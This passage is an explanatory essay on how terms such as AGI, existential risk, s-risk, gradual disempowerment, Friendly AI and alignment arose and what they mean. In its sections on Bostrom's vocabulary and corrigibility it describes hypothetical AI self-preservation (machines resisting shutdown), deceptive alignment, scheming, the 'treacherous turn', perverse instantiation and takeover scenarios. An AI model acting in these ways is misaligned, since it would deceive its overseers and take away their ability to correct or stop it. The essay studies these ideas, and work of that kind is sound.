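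The AI researcher François Chollet would use another criterion, because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This is close to what Voss had in mind in 2002. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use problems that are easy for people but unlike anything a model has practised on. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private problems in the second version. The third version puts models in unfamiliar environments that they have to work out by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the environment as a whole. Their scores show that a model can be useful at professional work and still do very badly by this measure, but they don't settle the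 question for Astra, which is newer than both models.

### Does "AGI" refer to anything?

Aguilera Briones argues that "AGI" does not refer to a single, stable thing that everyone who uses the term has in mind. In this view, the rival tests proposed in the DeepMind, psychometric and Chollet approaches measure "three quantities" rather than giving "three estimates of one quantity". If so, better evidence about what models can do will not end the argument, because people disagree about which evidence counts. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in art and politics, where using a word also expresses a value judgement.

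The paper belongs to design science, a method in which researchers build a tool for a practical problem and then evaluate it. The tool here is a procedure for judging definitions. It asks whether a definition:

- gives a usable test
- requires breadth
- takes a clear position on autonomy
- specifies whom or what the machine has to match
- keeps the same meaning over time

A separate audit asks who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

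Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to a common claim from 2023 to 2025, that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only if AGI meant superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed on DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a broad scale. The claim was appealing largely because "well-educated adult" suggests all-round ability, although it covered only "many" tasks.

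In this demonstration, one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and adds that independent evaluators would have to repeat the exercise before anyone could call the procedure validated. But the main point, that reasonable definitions give different answers about the same system, doesn't depend on the scoring.

The definitions disagree most about systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others, as AI systems of the mid-2020s tend to be. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than any person, and kept learning as it went, would meet nearly all the definitions. The dispute over "AGI" could therefore fade as the weak spots disappear, though by then "superintelligence" might be the more accurate word. Transformative AI would remain an exception because it is defined by its effect on the world, which no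 level of ability guarantees.

### Contracts, forecasts and arguments about risk

For several years, the commercial rights of OpenAI and Microsoft depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". The companies' partnership dates from 2019, and according to Aguilera Briones's account of the public record, its terms initially let OpenAI decide whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI arrived early, and Microsoft if it arrived late. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and removing technological milestones from the remaining payment arrangements.

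The two companies had reportedly also considered a purely financial test, which defined AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A profit figure is a poor definition of intelligence, but it is attractive in a contract because it is easy to check.

When Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September 2026, the announcement had much smaller consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That describes the briefing fairly, but it may be too cynical about the researchers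 who still use the term.

Forecasts depend on the definition too. Experts in the survey that Aguilera Briones cites gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Some forecasters ask when AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers adopt it. Summarising any of these forecasts in a headline as "experts predict AGI by" a certain year leaves out most of the information.

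In arguments about risk, the choice of term determines where the danger begins. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman would set limits at a later point. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. If OpenAI is right about Astra, and Aguirre means the same thing by AGI, then developers have already passed the first point where he wants them to stop, but have not yet reached OpenAI's proposed limits.

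Different arguments about existential risk depend on different levels of AI capability. The classic scenario, in which a machine outwits everyone who tries to switch it off, requires something close to superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion requires what Hendrycks and colleagues call "recursive AI", which can carry out all AI research and development without human input but might be mediocre at everything else. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work, depends on machines being better and cheaper than workers, so the relevant threshold is HLMI. An AI that could engineer a pandemic might arrive before any of these. The objection that superintelligence is still far off therefore applies only to the first scenario.

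## What makes a risk "existential"?

"Existential" describes how much of humanity's future a disaster would take away and whether anyone could get it back, whereas terms such as AGI and superintelligence describe machines. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the chance of one. Neither term is specific to AI, since the philosopher who introduced them was thinking of asteroids, engineered viruses and nanotechnology as well as badly programmed machines.

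### Bostrom's definition of 2002

Scholars had already written about the end of humanity when Nick Bostrom presented "existential risks" as his own term in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a Foresight Institute notice asking for comments on a draft. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) covered how people might die out and the ethics of letting it happen. Bostrom drew on Leslie's book but wanted a category that also included disasters that people survive but never recover from.

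Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would, if things went badly, "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also sorted risks in a grid by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare), which he later called "severity".

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
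|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A "terminal" outcome here is one that either kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects, so a life sentence in prison counts. The philosopher Émile Torres pointed out in the 2015 IEET essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that a reader using an ordinary dictionary would take "terminal" to mean the end of the human lineage. On that reading, the grid would contradict the definition of existential risk, which includes disasters with survivors.

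A global disaster is existential if humanity could never recover from it. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable. He thought both would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from them.

Whether something is a risk also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because nobody could rule out the disaster beforehand.

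He divided existential disasters into four classes. The definitions of three of these depend on "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has radically extended human abilities. In 2013 he replaced the four classes with four new ones that roughly correspond to them.

| Class in 2002 | What happens | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction |
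| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | Flawed realization |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value | Partly flawed realization, partly subsequent ruination |

Badly programmed superintelligence appears on Bostrom's lists of both bangs and shrieks. It is fourth among the bangs, which he ranked roughly by probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek version, it takes over and carries out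 its faulty goals without necessarily killing everyone. In another shriek, a superintelligence works as intended, but for a small group who choose its goals and impose their own values on the world.

The bang example has a problem that Bostrom doesn't discuss. A superintelligence built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life. If it killed everyone and kept running, intelligent life would not have died out, so strictly speaking the scenario isn't a bang. It would still be an existential catastrophe if the machine's future realised little of what was possible, but only under the half of the definition about "potential".

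### What changed in 2013

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction, or with the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition says "premature" because humanity cannot last forever. If our descendants achieved a good part of their potential and then died out when the universe ran down, Bostrom would call that an existential success. The word "desirable" means that applying the definition requires a judgment about which futures are worth having.

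He also extended the grid forward in time, so that a risk's scope can include many generations or nearly all future ones. Its severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing". Existential risks are at least crushing and affect almost every generation to come.

"Technological maturity" replaced posthumanity as the benchmark. A technologically mature civilisation has economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Permanent stagnation means never reaching maturity, whether because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. Flawed realization means reaching it in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the value. One example is a rich future run by machines with no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Many AI scenarios fit flawed realization better than the old category of bangs.

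In the paper, Bostrom also explains why permanence matters so much by quoting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them.

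Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 10^16 × 10^-8, or 100 million lives. He therefore proposes "maxipok", the rule of thumb that people acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. With so much at stake, it matters a great deal which outcomes the definition includes.

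### Global catastrophes and lost potential

Defining existential risk by permanent loss excludes most of the disasters that governments prepare for. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, used its title as a broader term for risks of serious damage to human well-being worldwide. The editors deliberately left the threshold vague, somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths.

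These thresholds measure the immediate harm, but whether a catastrophe is existential depends on what happens afterwards. The war Parfit describes, which leaves some survivors, would be a global catastrophe by any standard, but it would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the shortest well-known definition of an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), calling it "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction because extinction would destroy humanity's potential anyway. By "humanity" Ord means something close to Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future species descended from us could carry on our potential.

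It is harder to say what "potential" means. Greaves considers three readings:

- **The best future that is still possible.** Hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, so on this reading humanity might never lose any potential. A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow would leave the best possible future untouched.
- **The future we could expect if humanity acted as well as it could.** This assumes away the failures that people worry about, since a world dictatorship is a case of humanity not acting well.
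- **The expected value of the future,** which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves prefers this reading.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition similar to the third reading. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity did later escape, it would be odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the loss would not have been permanent. But it also seems wrong to deny that it was one, since people would have every reason to prevent it. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

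### A billion deaths or a permanent dictatorship

Some invented numbers illustrate this definition. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 units today, and immediate, painless extinction would be worth 0. In one case, a disaster kills a billion people, but humanity has a 95 percent chance of regaining its former prospects. In another, a dictatorship takes over the world without killing anyone, and people have a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing it.

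| | Disaster that kills a billion people | Dictatorship that kills no one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | 95% | 1% |
| Value of the future with recovery | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the future without recovery | 10 | 5 |
| Expected value afterwards | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 95.5 | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 |
| Share of value lost | 4.5% | About 94% |

The disaster's billion deaths hardly affect the result, because they are only one ten-millionth of the 10^16 future lives being counted. The dictatorship kills nobody but is an existential catastrophe, while the disaster is a global catastrophe.

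Greaves suggests that either 90 percent or 50 percent would be a reasonable threshold for "a large fraction". The dictatorship meets both. If the chance of overthrow were 10 percent, the expected value would be 14.5 units, and the loss of 85.5 percent would meet only the 50 percent threshold.

If people did overthrow the regime, the expected value would jump back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope".

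The result depends on the values of the person calculating it. Someone who cared only about people alive today would say that the disaster destroys about an eighth of what matters. If life under the dictatorship were 70 percent as good as life now, the dictatorship would destroy 30 percent. By those values, neither event reaches even the 50 percent threshold, so both are only global catastrophes, though the dictatorship is the worse one.

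Expected value also depends on whose probabilities we use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, while everyone outside its inner circle still hopes for a revolution. When people discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses. A careless reading of the definition would therefore make the discovery an existential catastrophe, even though the regime had already done the damage. Greaves prefers to fix this by counting only the changes that an event would cause, leaving out what it merely reveals.

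### Suffering and safety

Bostrom's category can include outcomes worse than extinction, but he doesn't name them separately. A footnote in the 2013 paper mentions that someone could extend the grid to "hellish severity", for states worse than death, but doesn't develop the idea. Researchers who prioritise preventing suffering took it up under the name "s-risk" ("suffering risk"). An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. These researchers wanted to distinguish futures that contain too little good from futures that contain enormous amounts of pain, such as one in which a civilisation creates huge numbers of artificial minds and mistreats them.

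S-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither category contains the other. Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without suffering. A civilisation could flourish for most of its members while its industries caused astronomical suffering to others, and whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how much the suffering outweighs the flourishing. In an example from Greaves, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, then dies, and life returns to normal. This case is hard to classify because the loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but it isn't permanent in the usual sense.

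"Existential safety" names the goal of protecting the whole human species. Engineers were already using "AI safety" for problems such as preventing self-driving cars from killing people, and solving those might or might not help with that goal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted AI researchers to ask which of their methods would still work on much more powerful systems. They wrote that the AI of the time was too limited to pose an existential risk, but that a safety technique that worked on it and failed on its successors could create a false sense of security. They also thought that fairness and accountability, which people often don't regard as safety problems, could become matters of existential safety once AI had a much larger effect on the world.

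"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (Critch and Krueger, 2020) introduces the term "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop. A system with quite narrow abilities could in principle do that, so the paper's argument does not depend on superintelligence, AGI or even human-level AI.

Critch and Krueger focus on human extinction. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses "AI existential safety" more broadly, to mean preventing risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Preventing a permanent AI-run dictatorship would count as AI existential safety under Burden's definition, but under Critch and Krueger's it would count only if the dictatorship threatened human survival.

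### Decisive, accumulative and gradual

In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites this remark in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an example of how people treat existential risks and social risks as separate. She thought too few people had asked whether one could turn into the other.

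She calls the familiar picture the decisive hypothesis. In it, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until an event triggers an unrecoverable collapse. Damage in one system spreads to others that depend on it, and feedback makes it worse. Once society is weak enough, even a modest event can trigger the collapse.

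Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made it hard to check anything, governments watch everyone, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Society might cope with any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

Kasirzadeh's account contrasts more sharply with Ord's than with Bostrom's. Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, "the decisive moment of human history". Bostrom's definition required suddenness only for bangs, and his whimpers are gradual by definition. Kasirzadeh adds a gradual path that begins with problems people already recognise.

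Her hypothesis still needs an argument that the collapse would be permanent. Bostrom thought that people might eventually rebuild even after a nuclear war caused a complete collapse, and held that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not happen. Although fragile institutions can explain why a society falls, they don't by themselves explain why its descendants would never build another.

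Most earlier writing about AI takeover described machines seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues wanted a term for people losing power without a seizure or a collapse, and called this "gradual disempowerment". In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but have no say, while in absolute disempowerment they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The two gradual ideas are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats "gradual or accumulative loss of control" as one kind of risk, defines it by Kasirzadeh's build-up and trigger, and illustrates it with an economy in which people can no longer earn a living. But that economy needs no trigger, because it could run smoothly and grow every year while people gradually lost their influence over it.

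Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out the feedback that would slow the process. In their scenarios, each problem feeds the next, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them. They also react to what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore lead to major conflict before the most capable systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed quietly, but it concerns how likely disempowerment is. Disempowerment could still be existential if it happened and people could never reverse it.

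### Whose idea of "potential"?

Bostrom's 2013 scheme lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a type of existential risk. A peaceful world that stayed at roughly today's level of technology for as long as Earth is habitable would count as permanent stagnation, though many people would call it a triumph. Bostrom also suggests that losing forever the chance to transform human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

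Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a general objection of this kind in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the most influential work on existential risk follows a "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, a utilitarian concern for total welfare, and the belief that the far future matters most. In their view, few people hold all these beliefs, so the approach should not determine which disasters count as the worst. They wanted researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of what kind of society is best. In essays written after the 2015 one, Torres has gone further and argued that the idea is dangerous, because if "potential" means astronomical numbers of future people, almost any harm to people alive today can seem justified to protect it.

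An example in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how much the definition depends on the choice of values. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics had kept most of those people from dying first. Bostrom noted that whether to accept this condition is a deep problem about value, and he left it unsolved.

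By 2013 Bostrom accepted that "existential risk" is partly an evaluative term, but he didn't think this made it useless. "Democracy" is also partly evaluative, yet nobody needs a moral theory to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy. Some futures are just as clearly failures. Few people would defend one in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology sits unused.

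He also argued that people need not be utilitarians to want to prevent existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams thought people owed some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. Others may feel a duty to preserve what their ancestors left them. And if we are unsure what is valuable, we have a reason to keep our options open until we, or our descendants, understand the question better. On that view, "potential" means whatever wiser people would choose, so it need not assume a particular vision of the future.

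These replies work well for extinction and permanent tyranny, which rule out nearly every vision of a good future. They work less well for the peaceful world with modest technology. Bostrom says that permanent stagnation has purely descriptive criteria. Their wording is descriptive, but treating stagnation as a loss comparable to extinction is a value judgement. The appeal to open options doesn't justify that judgement either, because it is an objection to a regime that makes progress impossible, but the definition also covers a free society that could always develop further and keeps deciding not to.

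Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids this difficulty because "value" in it means whatever we care about. Anyone who admires the modest world can give it a high value and deny that it is a catastrophe. But two people with different values could then agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

### The case for "extinction risk"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend "extinction risk" wherever that term is sufficient, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome and people broadly agree on its importance. The one-sentence statement on AI risk that many researchers and executives signed in 2023 also refers to extinction. Using "extinction risk" is simpler than keeping "existential" and narrowing its meaning, as Swoboda and colleagues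 propose, because readers don't have to learn a new definition.

Greaves first considers defining "extinction" as the end of the human species, but finds this not quite adequate. Every species ends eventually, so only a premature end is a catastrophe. Humans might also evolve into another species, or leave Earth, without anything having gone wrong. The resulting definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. For the next few decades, the ordinary meaning is close enough, except in scenarios where sentient machines outlive humans.

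The word "extinction" does not remove ethical disagreement either. Some philosophers think that failing to create future people harms nobody. Others put so much weight on suffering, or on what humans do to animals, that they doubt extinction would be bad overall. But people who disagree about how bad extinction would be can still agree on whether it has happened, which is not true of a loss of potential.

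The narrower term, however, excludes a nuclear war whose survivors never regain advanced technology, extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support, and the dictatorship in the worked example. It also excludes any AI scenario of gradual disempowerment in which people stay alive.

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone can also lead people to apply the term to the wrong event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although by then people had lost nearly everything worth having.

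*Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, defines the term without the word "potential". It defines an existential risk by its "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity" and gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. "Astronomically large" is no more exact than "drastic", but the examples show newcomers that the term covers more than extinction.

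## How did the terms spread from mailing lists to textbooks and open letters?

"Existential risk" spread through a paper, but many of the words that people use with it came from mailing lists. The Extropians, a group of transhumanists, launched their list in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, it hosted hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. Subscribers agreed to keep most of the early posts private, so it is often impossible to say who used a phrase first.

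Yudkowsky later ran his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank ideas about the future by how startling people find them. SL4 was for people already comfortable with ideas like superintelligence, so its members had little need for terms that outsiders would understand.

### "Friendly AI"

The first name for the remedy was "Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky (2001) used in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term described behaviour and did not imply that a machine would have human-like friendship instincts. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail as the AI improved.

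Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a planet where political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side was safer. He wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood Friendliness.

The capital F marked a technical term, but the word's ordinary meaning kept causing confusion. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), glossed the term as "nice rather than hostile". LessWrong's wiki entry, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, explained that a Friendly AI need not be fun to hang out with. Its editors argued over whether to write "unfriendly" or "unFriendly", and one of them thought that confusing the two was the kind of error that could cause human extinction. They also disagreed about whether an AI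 counts as Friendly if it flips a coin, then destroys humanity on heads and solves a mathematical problem on tails. If "Friendly" just meant having a good effect, this AI would qualify half the time. The editors eventually agreed that a system should be judged by the effects people can expect before the coin lands.

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to build a Friendly AI, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse it with Singularity University, which had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012. Burden dates the change to 2012, perhaps because of that sale. The institute deliberately chose a bland name, after researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). A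 reader in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* thought "Singularity" had largely lost its meaning anyway.

MIRI kept the term "Friendly AI" for almost two years after changing its own name. According to the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, and had switched to "aligned AI" by November 20. MIRI's staff wanted a more neutral term. They felt that "Friendliness" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values, when they also meant to include methods such as limiting what it could do. This scope was broader than that of the 2001 programme, which had ruled out relying on an AI's limitations.

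The old term "friendly" still has defenders. In a comment on *Alignment and Safety, part one*, a reader argues that an ant has little reason to care whether a vastly superior intelligence is "aligned" with its goals, as long as it is friendly to ants.

### The vocabulary of Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year MIRI changed its terminology. It brought together several terms that had been circulating in papers and drafts.

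| Term | Meaning | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem | How people can make sure that a superintelligence they build acts in their interests | Mostly replaced by "alignment problem" |
| Orthogonality thesis | More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal | Current |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals | Current, alongside "power-seeking" |
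| Treacherous turn | An AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win | Less common than "deceptive alignment" and "scheming" |
| Perverse instantiation | An AI achieves its stated goal in a way that its designers never wanted | Mostly replaced by "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" |

The control problem draws on the "principal-agent problem" in economics, which arises whenever someone hires another person and has to make sure they do what they were hired to do. Bostrom describes two such problems: the sponsors of an AI project have to trust their engineers, and the project then has to trust its AI. Readers disagreed from the start about whether the new term covered both. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading guide as the chapter notes discussed earlier, includes both in the control problem. John Danaher, in an essay for IEET, uses the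 term only for the problem between people and the AI.

The orthogonality thesis is older than the book. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compared intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible minds at nearly every point. A superintelligence could therefore spend its existence counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have the memory for complicated goals, or an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely or that engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they chose.

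The term "orthogonality thesis" picked up extra claims as it spread. In 2016 Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of the case for AI risk he denied, and his summary of the thesis included "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly grasps what is right will have some motivation to do it. Bostrom had said that his thesis didn't depend on rejecting such a view, since a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand morality. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements too "jargony" to judge and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. He therefore misunderstood the thesis even after reading a definition of it, partly because of the definition itself.

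Bostrom credited the idea of instrumental convergence to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had written about the "basic drives" of advanced AI in 2008. An AI with a goal for next year has a reason to still exist then and to still have the same goal. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filling out a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

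Work on this problem also produced the term "corrigibility", which is still used and means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Burden explains why this is hard for a machine that maximises a score. If being shut down scores too low, the machine will resist. If it scores too high, the machine will try to get people to shut it down. If the scores for shutting down and carrying on are exactly balanced, the machine has a reason to take big risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than perfectly.

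Muehlhauser used "treacherous turn" in 2012, citing Bostrom's unfinished book, so the phrase was in use two years before the book came out. He applied it to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which an intelligent computer program fakes its own death to grow in secret. The novel's earlier date doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from it.

Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" has a practical drawback because it names the moment when it is already too late. Until then, a safe AI and a treacherous one might behave identically in every test. Researchers wanted words for what the AI would be doing in the meantime. "Deceptive alignment" came from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and "scheming" became popular after a 2023 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who took "schemer" from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Both terms describe a hidden strategy, which people can look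 for before the AI acts on it. The question-and-answer page *What is a “treacherous turn”?* now uses the newer vocabulary to explain Bostrom's phrase, describing it as what happens when an AI is a "deceptively aligned schemer".

Perverse instantiation is easiest to see in a goal that looks harmless. In an example that Burden takes from Bostrom, people tell a machine to make a million paperclips and then stop. The machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps counting, and it has a reason to turn the whole planet into counting equipment.

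There is good evidence that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spread some of this language. The AI Impacts glossary cites the book by page number, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument made for a university seminar, uses "control problem" as a heading. But not all of the book's terms caught on. Hardly anyone uses "motivational scaffolding", which the glossary traces to pages 191 and 192. It means training a young AI on simple goals and replacing them later.

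### Words for machine-learning researchers

Most people who built AI systems did not think of themselves as working on superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, described the danger in terms they already used. In a November 2014 essay for the website Edge, which the Future of Humanity Institute quoted at length, he wrote that the main concern was machines that are very good at making decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not "spooky emergent consciousness".

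His explanation is partly mathematical. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a river, which gets *y*. If its objective is to make *x* as large as possible, it will set *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. Nobody told the controller to harm the river, but the river dries up because the objective doesn't include keeping water in it.

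Russell called the task of avoiding this the "value alignment problem". He wanted AI researchers to treat it as an ordinary part of their subject, as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. He also said they would need to solve it for fairly unintelligent machines that work around people. A student could therefore work on value alignment without an opinion about superintelligence.

In the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a researcher known as davidad traces how the term "alignment" spread. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from Russell's essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. It became popular in 2018, when it appeared in the names of Rohin Shah's newsletter (April) and the Alignment Forum (July). Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's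 book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

The people involved have confirmed only some of these links. Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly, and Christiano has described his own change of terminology. The sequence shows only that the Wikipedia edit and Christian's book came later, not that earlier uses influenced them.

When asked at an event, Russell said he had not coined the name. Both accounts can be true, since he could have passed on a word he had found elsewhere. A 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already discussed "value alignment", but davidad found only 18 citations of it and could not tell whether Russell had read it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the underlying worry in 1960, and *Timeline of AI safety* records that Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe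 cited him in 2016, which documents a debt to Wiener for the idea but not for the word.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, published an open letter on AI that leading researchers signed. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention superintelligence or existential risk, which appeared in an attached list of research priorities after more familiar topics such as checking that software meets its specification. A signatory could therefore support the research without endorsing Bostrom's argument.

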